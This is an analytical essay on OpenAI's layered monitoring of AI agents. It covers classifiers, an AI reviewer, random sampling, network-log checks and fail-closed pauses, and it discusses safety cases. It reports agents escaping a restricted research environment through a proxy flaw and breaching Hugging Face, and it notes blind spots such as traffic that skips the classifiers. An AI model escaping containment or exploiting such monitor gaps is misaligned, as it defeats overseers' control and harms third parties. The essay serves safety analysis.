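OpenAI treats its monitors as components that can miss things. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describes the monitoring system that the company made public in October. Lightweight classifiers look for worrying patterns inside the model and pass suspicious cases to an AI reviewer. AI investigators then examine what the reviewer flags. The classifiers may overlook unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag.

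That sample is a sensible way to find what the classifiers miss, but it will look clean if the reviewer overlooks the same behaviour. For sensitive work, a further layer compares the agent's record with network logs. This should help more with shared misses, since the logs are a separate source of evidence.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that frontier training runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer. For that activity, the 5% sample provides no check on the reviewer.

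OpenAI's rules also allow for false alarms and for people who don't respond. Under rules from August, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Under the September proposal, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, so the system fails closed. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

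The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why topology matters as much as accuracy. It began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in a proxy that stored software packages inside OpenAI's research environment. The September proposal therefore recommends attacking every service a model could reach during training, to find such flaws first.

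OpenAI has since replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before Hugging Face was breached in the real incident. The replay resembles fault injection, but OpenAI chose an incident it already understood, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. A real escape in September is better evidence, although one success can't establish a miss rate. The monitors flagged that escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

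OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) comes closest to a joint evaluation. OpenAI says it evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage and asks whether the combined protections are sufficient. It relies on several layers so that others can help if one fails. How much they help depends on how often the layers fail together, but The Indian Express does not list an estimate of joint failures among the requirements for a safety case.

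Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents from AI developers generally describe monitoring and access controls in detail, but often don't name a person or team responsible for keeping the underlying policies up to date. They also found that the public record lacks the operating data needed to estimate how likely each hazard is. Since full disclosure could help attackers, they suggest publishing summary figures and giving the complete data to an auditor in confidence.

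Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that better documents would be enough. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Developers under pressure to continue would then rely on unprincipled judgements, and the safety case would serve as a stamp of approval. This is a serious objection to using a safety case to decide whether development continues, but a weaker one to analysing monitors and models together. An analyst can find a shared cause of failure, and engineers can remove it, without anyone having to declare the whole system safe.
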